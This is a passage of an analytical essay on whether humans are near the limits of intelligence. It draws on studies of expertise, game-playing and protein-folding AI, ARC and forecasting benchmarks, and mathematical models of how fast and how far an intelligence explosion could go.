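Ericsson is right that an hour spent watching television doesn't count as an hour of training. But his strict definition doesn't fit great discoveries well. Nobody could have taught Galileo to make discoveries with a telescope, because nobody had made any before him. Even the figure of 61% leaves more than a third of the variation unexplained. Macnamara and colleagues cite a study in which some chess players became masters after little more than 3,000 hours of practice, while others needed more than 23,000.

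Practice seems to help most where people can learn from their mistakes. In the 2014 analysis, practice explained 24% of the variance in highly predictable activities, such as running, but only 4% in unpredictable ones, such as handling an emergency in an aircraft. Sotala reports in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* that weather forecasters develop real expertise because they soon find out whether they were right. Intelligence analysts often never find out, so experience teaches them much less. Scientists who work for years on one problem may be more like the analysts than the forecasters.

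### Precocious children and fast learners

The best evidence that early differences in ability matter comes from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which the psychologist Julian Stanley began in the United States in 1971. The researchers found children of about 12 or 13 who did well on the SAT, a university admissions test for much older students, and followed them into adulthood.

In *Who Rises to the Top?* (2013), Harrison Kell, David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow described 320 people who had scored among the top one in 10,000 in mathematical or verbal reasoning before they were 13. By age 38, about 44% had a doctorate, compared with roughly 2% of Americans.

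In a 2008 study of 1,586 people in the top 1% in mathematical ability, Park, Lubinski and Benbow compared those with the same level of degree, to separate the effect of ability from that of education. People who had scored higher at 13 were still more likely to have a patent or a scientific publication decades later. This is good evidence against the popular idea that extra ability stops mattering once a person has enough.

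A test score at 13 is weaker evidence about innate talent, because it also reflects what a child has already learned. High scorers may have had more help at home, and the attention they got afterwards could have helped them too. Most of them did not achieve anything that people would call genius.

Simonton, who developed the theory of blind variation, argues in Scientific American's *The Science of Genius* that great creators often master their field in less time than their less creative colleagues. People who learn faster also tend to have longer and more productive careers. The common rule that mastery takes ten years is only an average, and individuals vary enormously. Simonton estimates that genes explain at least 20% of the variation in creativity, though he thinks upbringing may still account for most of genius.

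He also points out that achievement depends on more than knowledge. Einstein knew less physics than many theorists of his time but did more with it. A high score on an intelligence test doesn't guarantee great achievements either. Marilyn vos Savant once held the world record for IQ and became known mainly for a newspaper column.

Prodigies, children who perform like adult professionals by about age ten, may show more directly which abilities speed up learning. Scientific American's *The Mind of the Prodigy* describes a study in which Joanne Ruthsatz and Jourdan Urbach tested eight of them. Their IQs ranged from 108 to 147, so some were not far above the average of 100. But all eight had better working memory than 99% of people. Working memory is the ability to keep information in mind while using it, such as remembering the last word of each sentence while reading the next.

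Ruthsatz and her colleagues later reported on 18 prodigies, nine of whom had taken part in earlier studies. The average IQ was 140 for the five in mathematics, 129 for the eight in music and 108 for the five in art. Surprisingly, the artists scored below average on spatial reasoning, but their working memory was also exceptional.

These samples are tiny, and the children in the first study had all appeared on national or international television. Without a group of equally gifted children who never became prodigies, we cannot tell how much working memory contributed. Years of music or mathematics may also have made the children better at the memory tests. Most elite experts in many fields were never prodigies, so an early start cannot be essential.

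### Howe's case for upbringing and hard work

In *Genius Explained*, the psychologist Michael Howe argues that much of what looks like a mysterious gift comes from upbringing and sustained work. He uses Mozart as a test case because Mozart was composing by four and toured Europe as a performer at about six.

Mozart's father probably wrote down his son's earliest pieces and may have improved them. Mozart's first seven piano concertos are largely arrangements of other composers' music, and he did not write one that critics now consider a masterwork until he was 21. John Hayes found a similar delay among 76 well-known composers, 73 of whom produced no major work before their tenth year of composing.

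Nobody knows how much Mozart practised as a child, but Howe supposes that Mozart's father made him play for three hours a day from the age of three. That would come to about 3,300 hours by his sixth birthday, roughly what a typical young musician today needs to become a good amateur. Audiences would never have heard a six-year-old with so much training.

When Mozart was 14, he reportedly wrote out Allegri's *Miserere*, a long choral work, after hearing it only once or twice. Howe explains this the same way he explains the memory of chess masters. Mozart had spent his life among musicians, so he would have recognised familiar patterns instead of remembering every note. The piece is also repetitive, and the evidence that his copy was accurate comes from one singer who could not compare it closely with the original.

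Howe and his colleagues also found that promising young musicians practised more than the others but needed just as many hours of practice to pass each grade, so they did not seem to learn faster. This contradicts Simonton's picture of the fast learner and differs sharply from the chess results. Perhaps grade examinations reward steady work more than chess does, or the young musicians varied less in ability.

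Howe's best point is that explaining achievement by a gift can be circular. If the only evidence for a child's gift is that the child plays brilliantly, the gift cannot explain the playing. But this argument is weaker against the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which measured reasoning ability long before the achievements it predicted.

He makes it plausible that Mozart's early feats needed no miracle, but he does not show that another child with the same training would have written *Don Giovanni*. Mozart's father also taught Mozart's sister, Nannerl, who became an excellent performer. But her case is not a fair comparison, because women in the 18th century had far fewer opportunities to become composers.

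Upbringing and inborn differences may also be hard to separate. A child who loves music will practise more, and parents will do more for a child who practises. Howe himself suspects that the most important inherited differences are in temperament. Newton, for example, read Descartes' *Geometry* until he got stuck, went back to the beginning, got a few pages further, and repeated this until he had mastered the book.

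Howe also regards "genius" as an honour that people award for achievements they admire, not a property like height. Einstein or Michael Faraday might have had less impact if they had been born 30 years earlier or later, even with the same abilities. Part of the gap in achievement between a genius and an equally able contemporary may therefore be due to luck.

### Why small advantages can have extreme results

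In 1957, the physicist William Shockley offered an explanation of how great achievers could accomplish many times more than others even if they have only somewhat more of the usual abilities. He had shared a Nobel Prize for the transistor, and later became notorious for racist claims about intelligence. In *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories*, he observed that a few scientists published many times as much as their colleagues.

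Shockley suggested that publishing a paper depends on eight abilities. A scientist has to find a good problem, work on it, recognise a worthwhile result, decide when to stop, write well, learn from criticism, submit the paper and make the changes the journal asks for. If each ability multiplies the effect of the others, someone who is 50% better at all eight publishes about 26 times as many papers (1.5⁸).

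| Advantage at each of the eight steps | Output compared with a typical scientist |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2.1 times |
| 25% | 6 times |
| 50% | 26 times |
| 100% | 256 times |

Differences in output are so large because the eight abilities multiply. If output depended on their average, someone 50% better at everything would produce only 50% more. Multiplication also means that a weakness in one ability reduces the benefit of all the others. A brilliant scientist who never submits a paper, for example, publishes nothing.

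Very high output will be rare if the eight abilities are unrelated, because few people are good at all eight. Suppose that each standard deviation of skill at a step raises output by 20%. The most productive person in 1,000 then produces about five times as much as a typical scientist if the abilities are independent, and about 90 times as much if the same people are good at everything. Real abilities are probably somewhere in between, since people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others.

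Shockley's model shows that extreme differences in output do not require a special mechanism, but he did not measure his eight abilities separately, so they may not be the true cause. Early success can produce a similar pattern by bringing a scientist more money, better colleagues and more attention. The model also measures output by the number of papers, regardless of their importance, yet Gregor Mendel became famous for a single paper on inheritance in peas.

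### What nobody can yet explain

No model can derive a person's achievements from measurements of their brain. In 2015, Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues combined studies of more than 8,000 people and found a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and IQ. Brain volume therefore explains about 6% of the variation in IQ, and IQ explains only part of what people achieve. Einstein's brain weighed about 1.23 kilograms, less than average.

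Studies of practice and ability are a weak test of whether genius depends on a special mechanism, because few of their participants were geniuses. But the known differences in memory, learning speed, temperament and opportunity could produce very large differences in achievement, so there is no strong reason to assume another cause.

If a few people achieve much more than others because of their mental abilities, improving those abilities beyond the human range should lead to greater achievements. In the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, people with more ability tended to achieve more, even within the top 1%. However, the study does not show what would happen beyond the highest scores, or how hard it would be to improve abilities that far. Sotala notes, for example, that working memory may depend on how well a brain separates relevant information from irrelevant, in which case giving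 a mind more storage would not be enough.

Shockley's model shows why the range of human achievement is a poor guide to how much improvement is possible beyond it. Suppose that each of the eight steps either succeeds or fails. A scientist who succeeds at each step half the time completes only one project in 256, so perfect performance would multiply the number of successes by 256. A scientist who succeeds at each step 90% of the time already completes 43% of projects and could improve only 2.3-fold, except by taking on more projects or harder ones. In both cases, a colleague who is 10% better at every step produces about twice as much, so the two colleagues' output would differ by the same factor whether the possible improvement was 256-fold or 2.3-fold.

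## Are people already close to the limit?

The range of human achievement is weak evidence of how much room there is above it. To find out, we have to compare people with the best possible performance, or at least with something that outperforms them. Chollet expects people to compare well, because he thinks they already learn nearly as efficiently as possible.

### Chollet's formula

*On the Measure of Intelligence* turns this efficiency into a formula. In simplified form, each task adds the following to a system's score, and the score is the average over all the tasks we care about:

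value × skill × difficulty / (priors + experience)

Priors are what the system already knows about the task. Experience is the relevant new information it gets from practice. Difficulty is how far the final test goes beyond what the priors and practice cover. The value of each task is a choice, and someone measuring human-like intelligence would give no weight to tasks that don't matter to people.

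Suppose the shortest program that does a task well enough is 1,000 bits long. A learner starts with 200 of those bits, so its priors are 0.2, and gets another 300 from practice, so its experience is 0.3. If the priors and the simplest program that handles the practice examples still leave 400 bits to work out, the difficulty is 0.4. For a given value and skill, the learner scores 0.4/(0.2 + 0.3), or 0.8. A slower learner that has to see the same information repeatedly might need 0.6 of experience to reach the same skill, and would score only 0.4/(0.2 + 0.6), or 0.5. A program with the whole solution built in scores zero however well it performs, because it had nothing to work out.

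Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, because they depend on Kolmogorov complexity. Chollet therefore recommends comparing systems with similar priors and checking which needs less practice to reach a fixed level of skill.

We can't work out from the formula how close people are to the limit. In 2019 Chollet saw no a priori reason to treat human efficiency as an upper bound, and he stressed how specialised the human intellect is. For example, people are remarkably good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but at finding the longest route they do worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest remaining point. They are good at fitting flat shapes together, much worse with solid ones, and almost helpless in four dimensions.

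### A ball that can only get rounder

Chollet went further in a series of posts in March 2026, where he compared greater intelligence to a rounder ball (quoted in Noahpinion's *What will more intelligence actually do for us?*). He accepted that even smart people are not quite at the optimum, and that machines will have other advantages, such as speed, unlimited working memory and perfect recall. But he thought people could get most of these advantages from external tools.

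In the earlier example of 1,000 equally likely theories, the optimum is about ten yes-or-no experiments. An investigator who needs 12 has little left to gain, while one who needs 500 could become 50 times as efficient. Chollet believes people are like the first investigator. He may be right, but nobody has measured how close people are to the optimum.

The economics writer Noah Smith, who publishes Noahpinion, had made a similar suggestion a year before. He thought people might be close to the theoretical maximum at a few things, such as finding patterns in sparse data and using them to make good judgements. He wrote that talking to the mathematician Terence Tao about mathematics is like talking to a superhuman, but that Tao would sound like any fairly smart person when talking about where to have lunch. This may be because the available facts about lunch don't support a much better answer.

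### What a notebook cannot do

Towell accepts that people learn from few examples about as efficiently as possible, but only on the kinds of problem that human evolution favoured. The no-free-lunch theorems imply that learning can be optimal only for a particular class of problems, and people may be far from optimal on problems our ancestors never met.

He also rejects the claim about tools. A notebook can store 500 variables, but its owner can still think about only seven or so at once, and so will miss any pattern that appears only when all 500 are considered together.

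One such pattern is a lamp that is on whenever an odd number of 500 switches are up. Someone who knows the positions of 499 switches still knows nothing about whether the lamp is on, so looking at seven at a time will never reveal a connection. But once somebody suggests the rule, anyone with a pencil can check it by going through the switches one by one. The notebook removes the limit on applying the rule, but thinking of the rule is still difficult. This supports Towell, although machines don't automatically escape the problem, since this pattern is notoriously hard for neural networks to learn from examples.

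People can also fit more into each of the seven places in working memory, as chess masters do when they remember a group of pieces as one chunk, and they can write a program to search for patterns they would never notice. Chollet's claim about tools is easier to defend the more the tools can do. But if a tool does nearly all of the thinking, it is odd to count the result as evidence that people were near the limit.

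### Chollet's 2017 essay and Yudkowsky's reply

Chollet had already argued against an intelligence explosion in a 2017 essay. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered it point by point in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

The essay denied that general intelligence exists. An octopus's intelligence is specialised in being an octopus, and a human's in being human. Chollet, too, cited the no-free-lunch theorem. Yudkowsky gave the usual reply, that the real world has patterns, and used coins to show how one learner can be more general than another. One simple rule for predicting coin tosses, which goes back to Laplace, says that after *M* heads and *N* tails the chance of heads on the next toss is

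(*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2)

If a biased coin has landed heads 146 times out of 200, the rule gives 147/202, or 72.8%, as the chance of heads on the next toss. Somebody who knew that the true figure was 73% would hardly predict the next toss any better. In Chollet's terms, the ball is already round. But if the coin alternates between heads and tails, the rule stays close to 50% forever, while a person soon predicts every toss. A learner can be almost perfect on one class of problems and useless on a slightly wider one. For all we know, people are in the same position relative to some wider class.

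Chollet also argued that if intelligence were what mattered, people with extraordinary IQs would take over the world or solve every outstanding problem, and they don't. Yudkowsky answered that all humans have nearly the same brain. Einstein's was not 100 times larger than other people's or 10,000 times faster, so his career tells us little about what a brain that large or fast could do. By the same reasoning, one could conclude that people will never reach the Moon because even the smartest chimpanzees don't build rockets.

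Chollet also argued that the brain is only one part of a larger system. A gifted child born 10,000 years ago would have learned one language with a few thousand words and never seen writing. He expected that a superhuman brain in a human body would achieve little more today than a smart person does, because achievements come from civilisation as a whole. Yudkowsky countered with a chess game in which Garry Kasparov, then world champion, beat thousands of people who chose their moves together online with the help of four masters. People evidently combine their abilities badly, perhaps because speech is a slow way to connect brains. If brains were never the bottleneck, AI researchers who thought 1,000 times faster would make progress no faster, which Yudkowsky also doubted.

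On each of these points Yudkowsky shows that Chollet's conclusion doesn't follow, but this doesn't show that intelligence far beyond ours is possible. His main positive example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that started with only the rules of Go and surpassed all human players within three days. But it played 4.9 million games against itself in that time, while a professional who played ten games a day for 50 years would play fewer than 200,000. AlphaGo Zero became far better at Go than any human, but by Chollet's measure it was a much worse learner.

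### No single scale of minds

Chilson and Schwitzgebel think there is no single scale of intelligence on which people could be close to a limit. To build one, somebody would have to list every kind of task, decide how much each counts, and combine the results. One reasonable scheme might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, and another equally reasonable one a completely different number.

They add that people are a poor reference point. We can't sense electric fields in water, communicate by echolocation or work out 100 digits of pi in our heads, and most places in the universe would kill us at once. In people, high IQ scores go along with other abilities, but there is no reason to expect the same pattern in a system built differently, so a high score wouldn't establish that a machine has those abilities too.

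Notes from the Circus' *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* makes a related complaint about forecasts of AI progress. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, compared successive GPT models to a preschooler, a schoolchild and a smart high-school student. Extending that series as a straight line assumes that the steps between school grades are equal increases in a single quantity.

Some comparisons are meaningful even without a single scale. If one system is better than another at every task on the list, it ranks higher however we weight the tasks. Individual tasks also often have an agreed score, and sometimes a known maximum. So the best evidence about how close people are to the limit comes from individual fields.

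### Chess, draughts and Go

In draughts (checkers), the best human was probably very close to the limit. Marion Tinsley, who dominated the game from the 1950s to the 1990s, lost fewer than ten competitive games in more than 40 years. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues proved by computer that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, so even a perfect player could have beaten Tinsley only if Tinsley made a mistake.

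People are further behind in chess. Magnus Carlsen's highest rating was 2882, while the best programs are rated around 3600 on lists based on games between engines. The two scales don't match exactly, but if they did, a 700-point lead would mean odds of about 56 to 1 in the engine's favour.

Nobody knows how a perfect player would do against these engines. If chess is a draw with best play, as most experts believe, there is little room above them on the rating scale. A perfect player that won one game in ten against today's best engine and drew the rest would score 55%, a lead of only 35 rating points. If it won half the games and drew the others, it would lead by 191 points. Top engines draw with each other so often from the normal starting position that organisers make them start from unbalanced openings. This suggests little headroom remains, though similar engines may also draw because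 they miss the same mistakes.

Computers have worked out perfect play for every chess position with up to seven pieces. In one of these positions, the stronger side needs 549 moves to force checkmate. Human experts had never suspected that such wins existed. So even after centuries of study, people were far from perfect in some positions with very few pieces.

The gap in Go is even larger. DeepMind rated the version of AlphaGo that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 at 3,739, and the final version of AlphaGo Zero at 5,185. This lead of 1,446 points would mean odds of about 4,000 to 1 in AlphaGo Zero's favor, although ratings based on games between similar programs can exaggerate the difference.

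However, Go programs are not close to perfect in every position. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and their colleagues trained an opponent to look for weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest programs, and it won more than 97% of its games against a version that was far better than any human. Ordinary amateurs could beat this opponent, but it exploited a type of position that KataGo misjudged. The amateur Kellin Pelrine learned the method and, without a computer's help, won 14 of 15 games against a top program. In Go, there is therefore a gap between people and machines and another between those machines and perfect play.

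### Protein structure

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Towell's main example of a problem that doesn't fit into human working memory is predicting that shape from the chain, because thousands of parts influence each other at once. People tried for decades, with supercomputers, and did not solve the problem until DeepMind built AlphaFold, which did.

The evidence comes from CASP, a contest in which teams predict structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published. One of its scores is the average of the percentages of amino acids placed within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their measured positions. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, a little less than the width of an atom.) If the percentages are 80, 90, 98 and 100, the score is 92. In 2020 AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4. The organisers regard a score of about 90 as comparable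 to the accuracy of laboratory methods, so on this measure predictions for many single proteins had little room to improve.

No person can do anything similar by thought alone, but Towell exaggerates how helpless people were. In 2011, players of Foldit, a computer game about folding proteins, helped work out the structure of a viral enzyme after specialists had failed for more than a decade. Human spatial judgement could contribute something when software handled the details.

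AlphaFold is also hard to place in the dispute about tools. People built it, and any biologist can use it, so Chollet could count it among the tools that give people a machine's advantages. But the biologists who use it can't follow how it arrives at its answers. Its success shows that unaided human thought was far below the limit for this task. It doesn't show that AlphaFold learns efficiently, because AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 known structures, far more than anyone could study.

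### The ARC tests

Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) to test learning efficiency instead of skill. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids, a "before" and an "after". The test-taker must work out the rule and draw the "after" for a new grid, with every square correct. The puzzles require only knowledge that Chollet considers nearly innate, such as objects, counting and simple geometry. The evaluation puzzles are supposed to be new to both the system and its developers.

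In his reply to Chollet, Towell cited ARC as evidence of human superiority, with people scoring about 85% and AI systems well below. That comparison is out of date for the original test. By July 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, had verified a score of 98% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 52 cents per puzzle.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grids with small games whose rules the player has to discover. People can solve all of them. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reported that the best AI models scored below 1%, and that Chollet said any rapid improvement would be real progress towards artificial general intelligence. Such an improvement came within six months, according to the foundation's own results.

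| Date (2026) | Model | Score on ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, provider's harness | 99.9% |

The last two rows show results for the same model on the same day, using different harnesses. A harness is the software that connects a model to the test, telling the model what happens in the game and carrying out its moves. The standard harness is the same for every company, so 62.7% is the fairer figure for comparing models. The other harness uses features that OpenAI designed to manage what information stays available to the model during the game.

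Better management of its notes raised the model's score from less than two-thirds of the available points to nearly all of them. This gives some support to Chollet's view that external aids can make up for a limited memory, though here the aids helped a machine. The foundation does not claim that Astra has reached artificial general intelligence.

The scores also aren't proof that these models learn as efficiently as people. Chollet's formula divides by priors as well as by experience, and a model has had an enormous amount of training before it takes the test. Its developers can also generate similar games for practice, even if they never see the real ones. And because the designers chose puzzles that people can solve, we can't tell from a score of 100% how far beyond people a system has gone.

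### Forecasting and persuasion

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think games like chess are the exception. In a passage that Noahpinion quotes, they argue that many tasks have a high "irreducible error", meaning mistakes that nobody can avoid because the events are partly random. They expect that people are close to the limit on such tasks, and that AI will not forecast events such as elections much better than trained humans, particularly teams. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests.

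Irreducible error affects a forecaster's Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Suppose a candidate's true chance of winning is 70%.

| Forecast | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.22 |
| 70% | 0.21 |

Even a perfect forecast scores 0.21, and one that is off by ten percentage points scores only slightly worse. If human experts already score 0.22, a machine can beat them by at most 0.01.

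But the 70% depends on what the forecaster knows. With better polls, or a careful reading of thousands of local reports, the right forecast might be 95%, for an expected score of about 0.05. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument supports a limit on what more intelligence can do with the same information. The argument is much weaker where a machine can find and use information that people overlook. Such a machine's forecasts could keep improving until chaos or missing data stopped them.

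The results of forecasting competitions are still ambiguous. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported an average Brier score (lower is better) of 0.081 for superforecasters, who are chosen for their excellent records, and 0.101 for the best language model. It extrapolated that models would match superforecasters around November 2026, give or take a year or so. In the summer of 2025, a system from the British company Mantic came eighth in the Metaculus Cup, ahead of hundreds of human entrants. These results show machines catching up with people, which is compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's view. They would be wrong only if machines became clearly better than good human teams.

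There is already evidence that people are not close to the limit in persuasion. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems were more persuasive than debating champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. If that holds up, the canvassers achieved little more than a third of what was possible on the same task, and perhaps much less.

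The broader idea that trained humans are near the ceiling in persuasion looks wrong. The original prediction can still be defended, because a donation costs money but need not be against the donor's interests. People may resist much harder when someone tries to talk them into something that would harm them.

### Learning efficiency and capability

People still seem to learn from far less data than machines do. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The sample efficiency black hole* estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens (words or pieces of words) by adulthood, whereas developers train leading models on tens to hundreds of trillions. That is 50,000 times as much text at 10 trillion tokens and 500,000 times as much at 100 trillion. A student might do a textbook problem once or twice, while a model in training may attempt each one hundreds or thousands of times.

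This comparison somewhat overstates people's advantage. People also learn from what they see and touch, and they don't grow up knowing law, organic chemistry and 50 languages. They inherit priors from evolution as well, though the whole human genome would fit into less than a gigabyte. Even with generous allowances for these differences, today's training methods look inefficient compared with how a child learns.

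But people's large lead over today's machines doesn't show how close they are to the optimum. Differences between people also hint that most have room to improve, since some chess players need several times as much practice as others to become masters. Bad training or a late start may explain some of that difference, but it is hard to believe that the fastest and slowest learners are both within a few per cent of the best possible. Chollet could be right about the fastest human learners on the kinds of problem that suit them, but the evidence doesn't show that he is, and his own examples of routes and four-dimensional shapes suggest that the claim fails for other problems.

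People are not close to the limit of capability at every task. Machines far outperform us at chess, Go and protein structure prediction, even though they learned less efficiently than we do. The best human draughts player was already close to perfect play, and people may also be close to the limit at forecasting an election from the published polls. For most work, such as running a company or designing an experiment, nobody knows what the best possible performance would look like, so we can find out how much improvement is possible only when something starts to do better than people.

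## How far and how fast could AI progress before it stops?

Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at all intellectual work could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) quotes Good's view that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

The argument for an intelligence explosion requires that machines can become far more intelligent than humans, but not that intelligence can grow without limit. If each machine can design a successor twice as capable on some measure, ten generations would bring about a thousandfold improvement, which a ceiling at a million times the human level would not prevent. A ceiling 10% above the human level would prevent the explosion, however good the machines were at design.

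Good also assumed, without defending it, that a given increase in a designer's intelligence leads to an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. The philosopher David Chalmers calls this the "proportionality thesis". Yudkowsky describes one way it could fail, in which easy improvements run out so quickly that an AI system's gains grow only with the logarithm of the work it puts in. The system would gain log₂ 1,000, or 9.97, units from 1,000 units of work. Reinvesting that gain would raise the next round's yield only to 9.98 units.

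Yudkowsky illustrates the opposite case with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi started in Chicago in 1942. On average, each neutron led to 1.0006 new ones, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. When Fermi shut the reactor down after 28 minutes, the number had grown about 16,000-fold, even though the reactor contained a finite amount of uranium.

### Growth that reaches infinity on paper

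Ord starts from an equation that economists and AI researchers often use for this kind of feedback:

dA/dt = kA^r

*A* is a measure of capability, dA/dt is how fast it rises, and *k* sets the overall pace. The exponent *r* determines how much present capability speeds up further growth. If *r* is 0, present capability doesn't affect the pace, and growth is linear. If *r* is 1, doubling capability doubles the pace, and growth is exponential. If *r* is greater than 1, doubling capability more than doubles the pace.

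The table shows what happens when *A* and *k* both start at 1 and we measure time in years.

| Time | *r* = 0 | *r* = 1/2 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 years | 1.50 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 0.9 years | 1.90 | 2.10 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 0.99 years | 1.99 | 2.24 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 1 year | 2.00 | 2.25 | 2.72 | infinite |

When *r* is 2, the first doubling takes six months, the next three months and the one after that six weeks, so infinitely many doublings fit into one year. Capability becomes infinite in a finite time for any *r* above 1, though it may take longer. When *r* is 1.1, for example, it takes ten years.

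The value of *r* could exceed 1 even though research yields less and less for the same effort. In the usual economic models, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the pace, because they duplicate each other's work, and each discovery makes the next one harder. But if AI systems do the research, making their software more efficient also adds researchers, because the same computers can run more copies. In these models, *r* is 1 + λ − β, where λ measures how much extra researchers help and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, so growth explodes if λ is greater than β.

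Ord points out that *A* measures efficiency in such a model, so the model describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, not in intelligence. He treats the result as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on making their successors smarter.

He also shows that accelerating growth need not reach infinity in a finite time. If d*A*/dt = *A* log *A*, capability eventually outgrows every exponential but stays finite at any given time. This could happen if *A* is the number of AI researchers and each becomes slightly more productive as the others share their findings. Models that allow only powers of *A* leave this case out.

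### Improvement comes in rounds

In the equation, every tiny gain immediately speeds up the next, but real AI systems improve in rounds, because a developer has to finish a new system before anyone can use it to build another. The generation time is how long one round takes.

Suppose *r* is 2 again, but the gain arrives only once a year. Each year we add the square of the current capability, so it goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. This is much faster than exponential growth, but capability is finite in every year. The continuous version becomes infinite after one year, when this one has only reached 2.

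Ord proves that capability becomes infinite in a finite time if and only if infinitely many rounds of improvement take a finite total time and produce an infinite total gain. To meet the first condition, the rounds must get shorter quickly enough. Rounds of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, ... of a year take one year in total, but the total for rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/3, ... of a year grows without limit, even though these rounds also shrink towards zero.

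The size of each gain therefore matters little. A system whose capability grows by 1, then 1/2, then 1/3, and so on becomes infinitely capable within a year if its rounds of improvement take 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, ... of a year. But if the *n*th round takes 1/*n* of a year, capability never becomes infinite, even if every round multiplies it by a large factor.

Solomonoff, whose method of prediction AIXI uses, worked out an example in 1985. Computers double in speed every two years, and AI systems that run on them take over the work of making them faster. After the first doubling, the AI systems work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on:

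2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 4

In theory, computers become infinitely fast after four years. The roboticist Hans Moravec later showed that the speed doesn't have to double with each generation. It still becomes infinite in a finite time if the *n*th generation is *n*² times as fast as the first, but not if it is only *n* times as fast.

After ten doublings in Solomonoff's example, 3.996 years have passed, and the next doubling has to take 17 hours. Nobody could design and manufacture a new generation of chips in that time, however fast they could think. If no doubling can take less than three months, the first four still take 3.75 years, but after that computers double in speed four times a year. They then become 16 times as fast every year, which is very fast growth but only exponential.

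Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times could get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI system might redesign the software around a model in seconds, but it would soon run out of useful changes if the model itself stayed the same. Better training methods take months to develop. A successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique for printing the finest patterns on chips, could take decades. AI might shorten these times considerably, but each probably has a minimum.

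### Where growth could level off

A minimum generation time limits how fast capability can grow, not how high. Ord lists six kinds of ceiling that could stop it altogether:

- the limits of intelligence itself, which apply even to a perfect reasoner
- the limits of intelligence for a given amount of matter and energy, since our solar system has only one of the galaxy's 200 billion stars
- the limits of a type of hardware, such as silicon chips
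- the limits of a type of algorithm, such as neural networks
- the limits of the training data, which lack much of what people know but never put into words
- the limits of the AI system that starts the process, which could make growth stall before it reaches any of the others

An intelligence explosion could stop long before the first of these ceilings, although discussions often assume that it would continue that far and produce a perfectly rational mind. Explosions that start from different designs could also stop at different levels. In *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI*, Yampolskiy suggests instead that if intelligence has an upper limit, all self-improving systems will reach it and converge on the same design, the shortest program with that level of ability. This would require every system to overcome the shortcomings of its original design, which nothing guarantees.

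Ord thinks a plausible intelligence explosion would go through several phases. As long as people do all the research, capability grows exponentially at a human pace. As AI does more of the work, each round of research takes less time and the growth rate rises. Once the rounds cannot get any shorter, growth is exponential again, but at a machine's pace. Finally, growth slows and capability levels off below some ceiling.

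Progress could be dangerously fast even without any of this. If AI made research ten times as fast and nothing else changed, each year would bring a decade of progress at the old pace. Ord notes that society would have much less time to learn from moderately powerful systems before far more powerful ones arrived.

### How much better could software get?

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) roughly estimates how far AI is from some of these ceilings. It measures progress in "effective compute", which combines computing power with how well the software uses it. Software that needs half as many operations to produce the same result doubles effective compute.

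Forethought, a research organisation, estimates that a human brain performs about 10²⁴ operations while learning over a lifetime. In March 2025 it guessed that training a future GPT-6 would take 10²⁹. If each of GPT-6's operations is as useful as one of the brain's, people learn about 100,000 times as efficiently as it would.

Davidson and Houlden estimated in 2025 that software could improve on the brain by a further factor of 10⁴ to 10¹⁰, because people spend little of their lives in focused study, much of the material they learn from is poor, and evolution had to build their brains from living cells. That would make the total room for improvement a factor of 10⁹ to 10¹⁵, with a midpoint of 10¹².

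These figures are very uncertain, and Forethought presents them as rough. If GPT-6 took 10²⁷ operations instead, for example, the gap between it and a person would be only a factor of 1,000. It is even harder to estimate how much further AI could improve on the brain, because nobody has built anything that learns better than a person in every area.

Tadepalli combines several estimates of how quickly AI software is becoming more efficient and arrives at about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, a trillionfold improvement would take about 30 years, or three if AI made research ten times as fast. The comparison with Forethought's estimate is loose, because Tadepalli is mainly interested in how efficiently models run, while Forethought estimates how efficiently they can be trained.

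Better hardware would allow further progress. Forethought thinks that chips could become about 200 times as energy-efficient with the current technology, and about 3 million times as efficient before they reached Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. The second figure is smaller than the 240-million-fold gap between the energy Nvidia's H100 uses per operation and the minimum for erasing one bit, because Forethought starts from a more efficient chip and assumes that each operation erases about ten bits.

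| What improves | Room for growth in effective compute |
|---|---|
| Software | 10¹² |
| Software and chip design | 10¹⁸ |
| Software, chip design and number of chips, with solar energy captured on Earth | 10²³ |
| The same, with all of the Sun's energy | 10³² |

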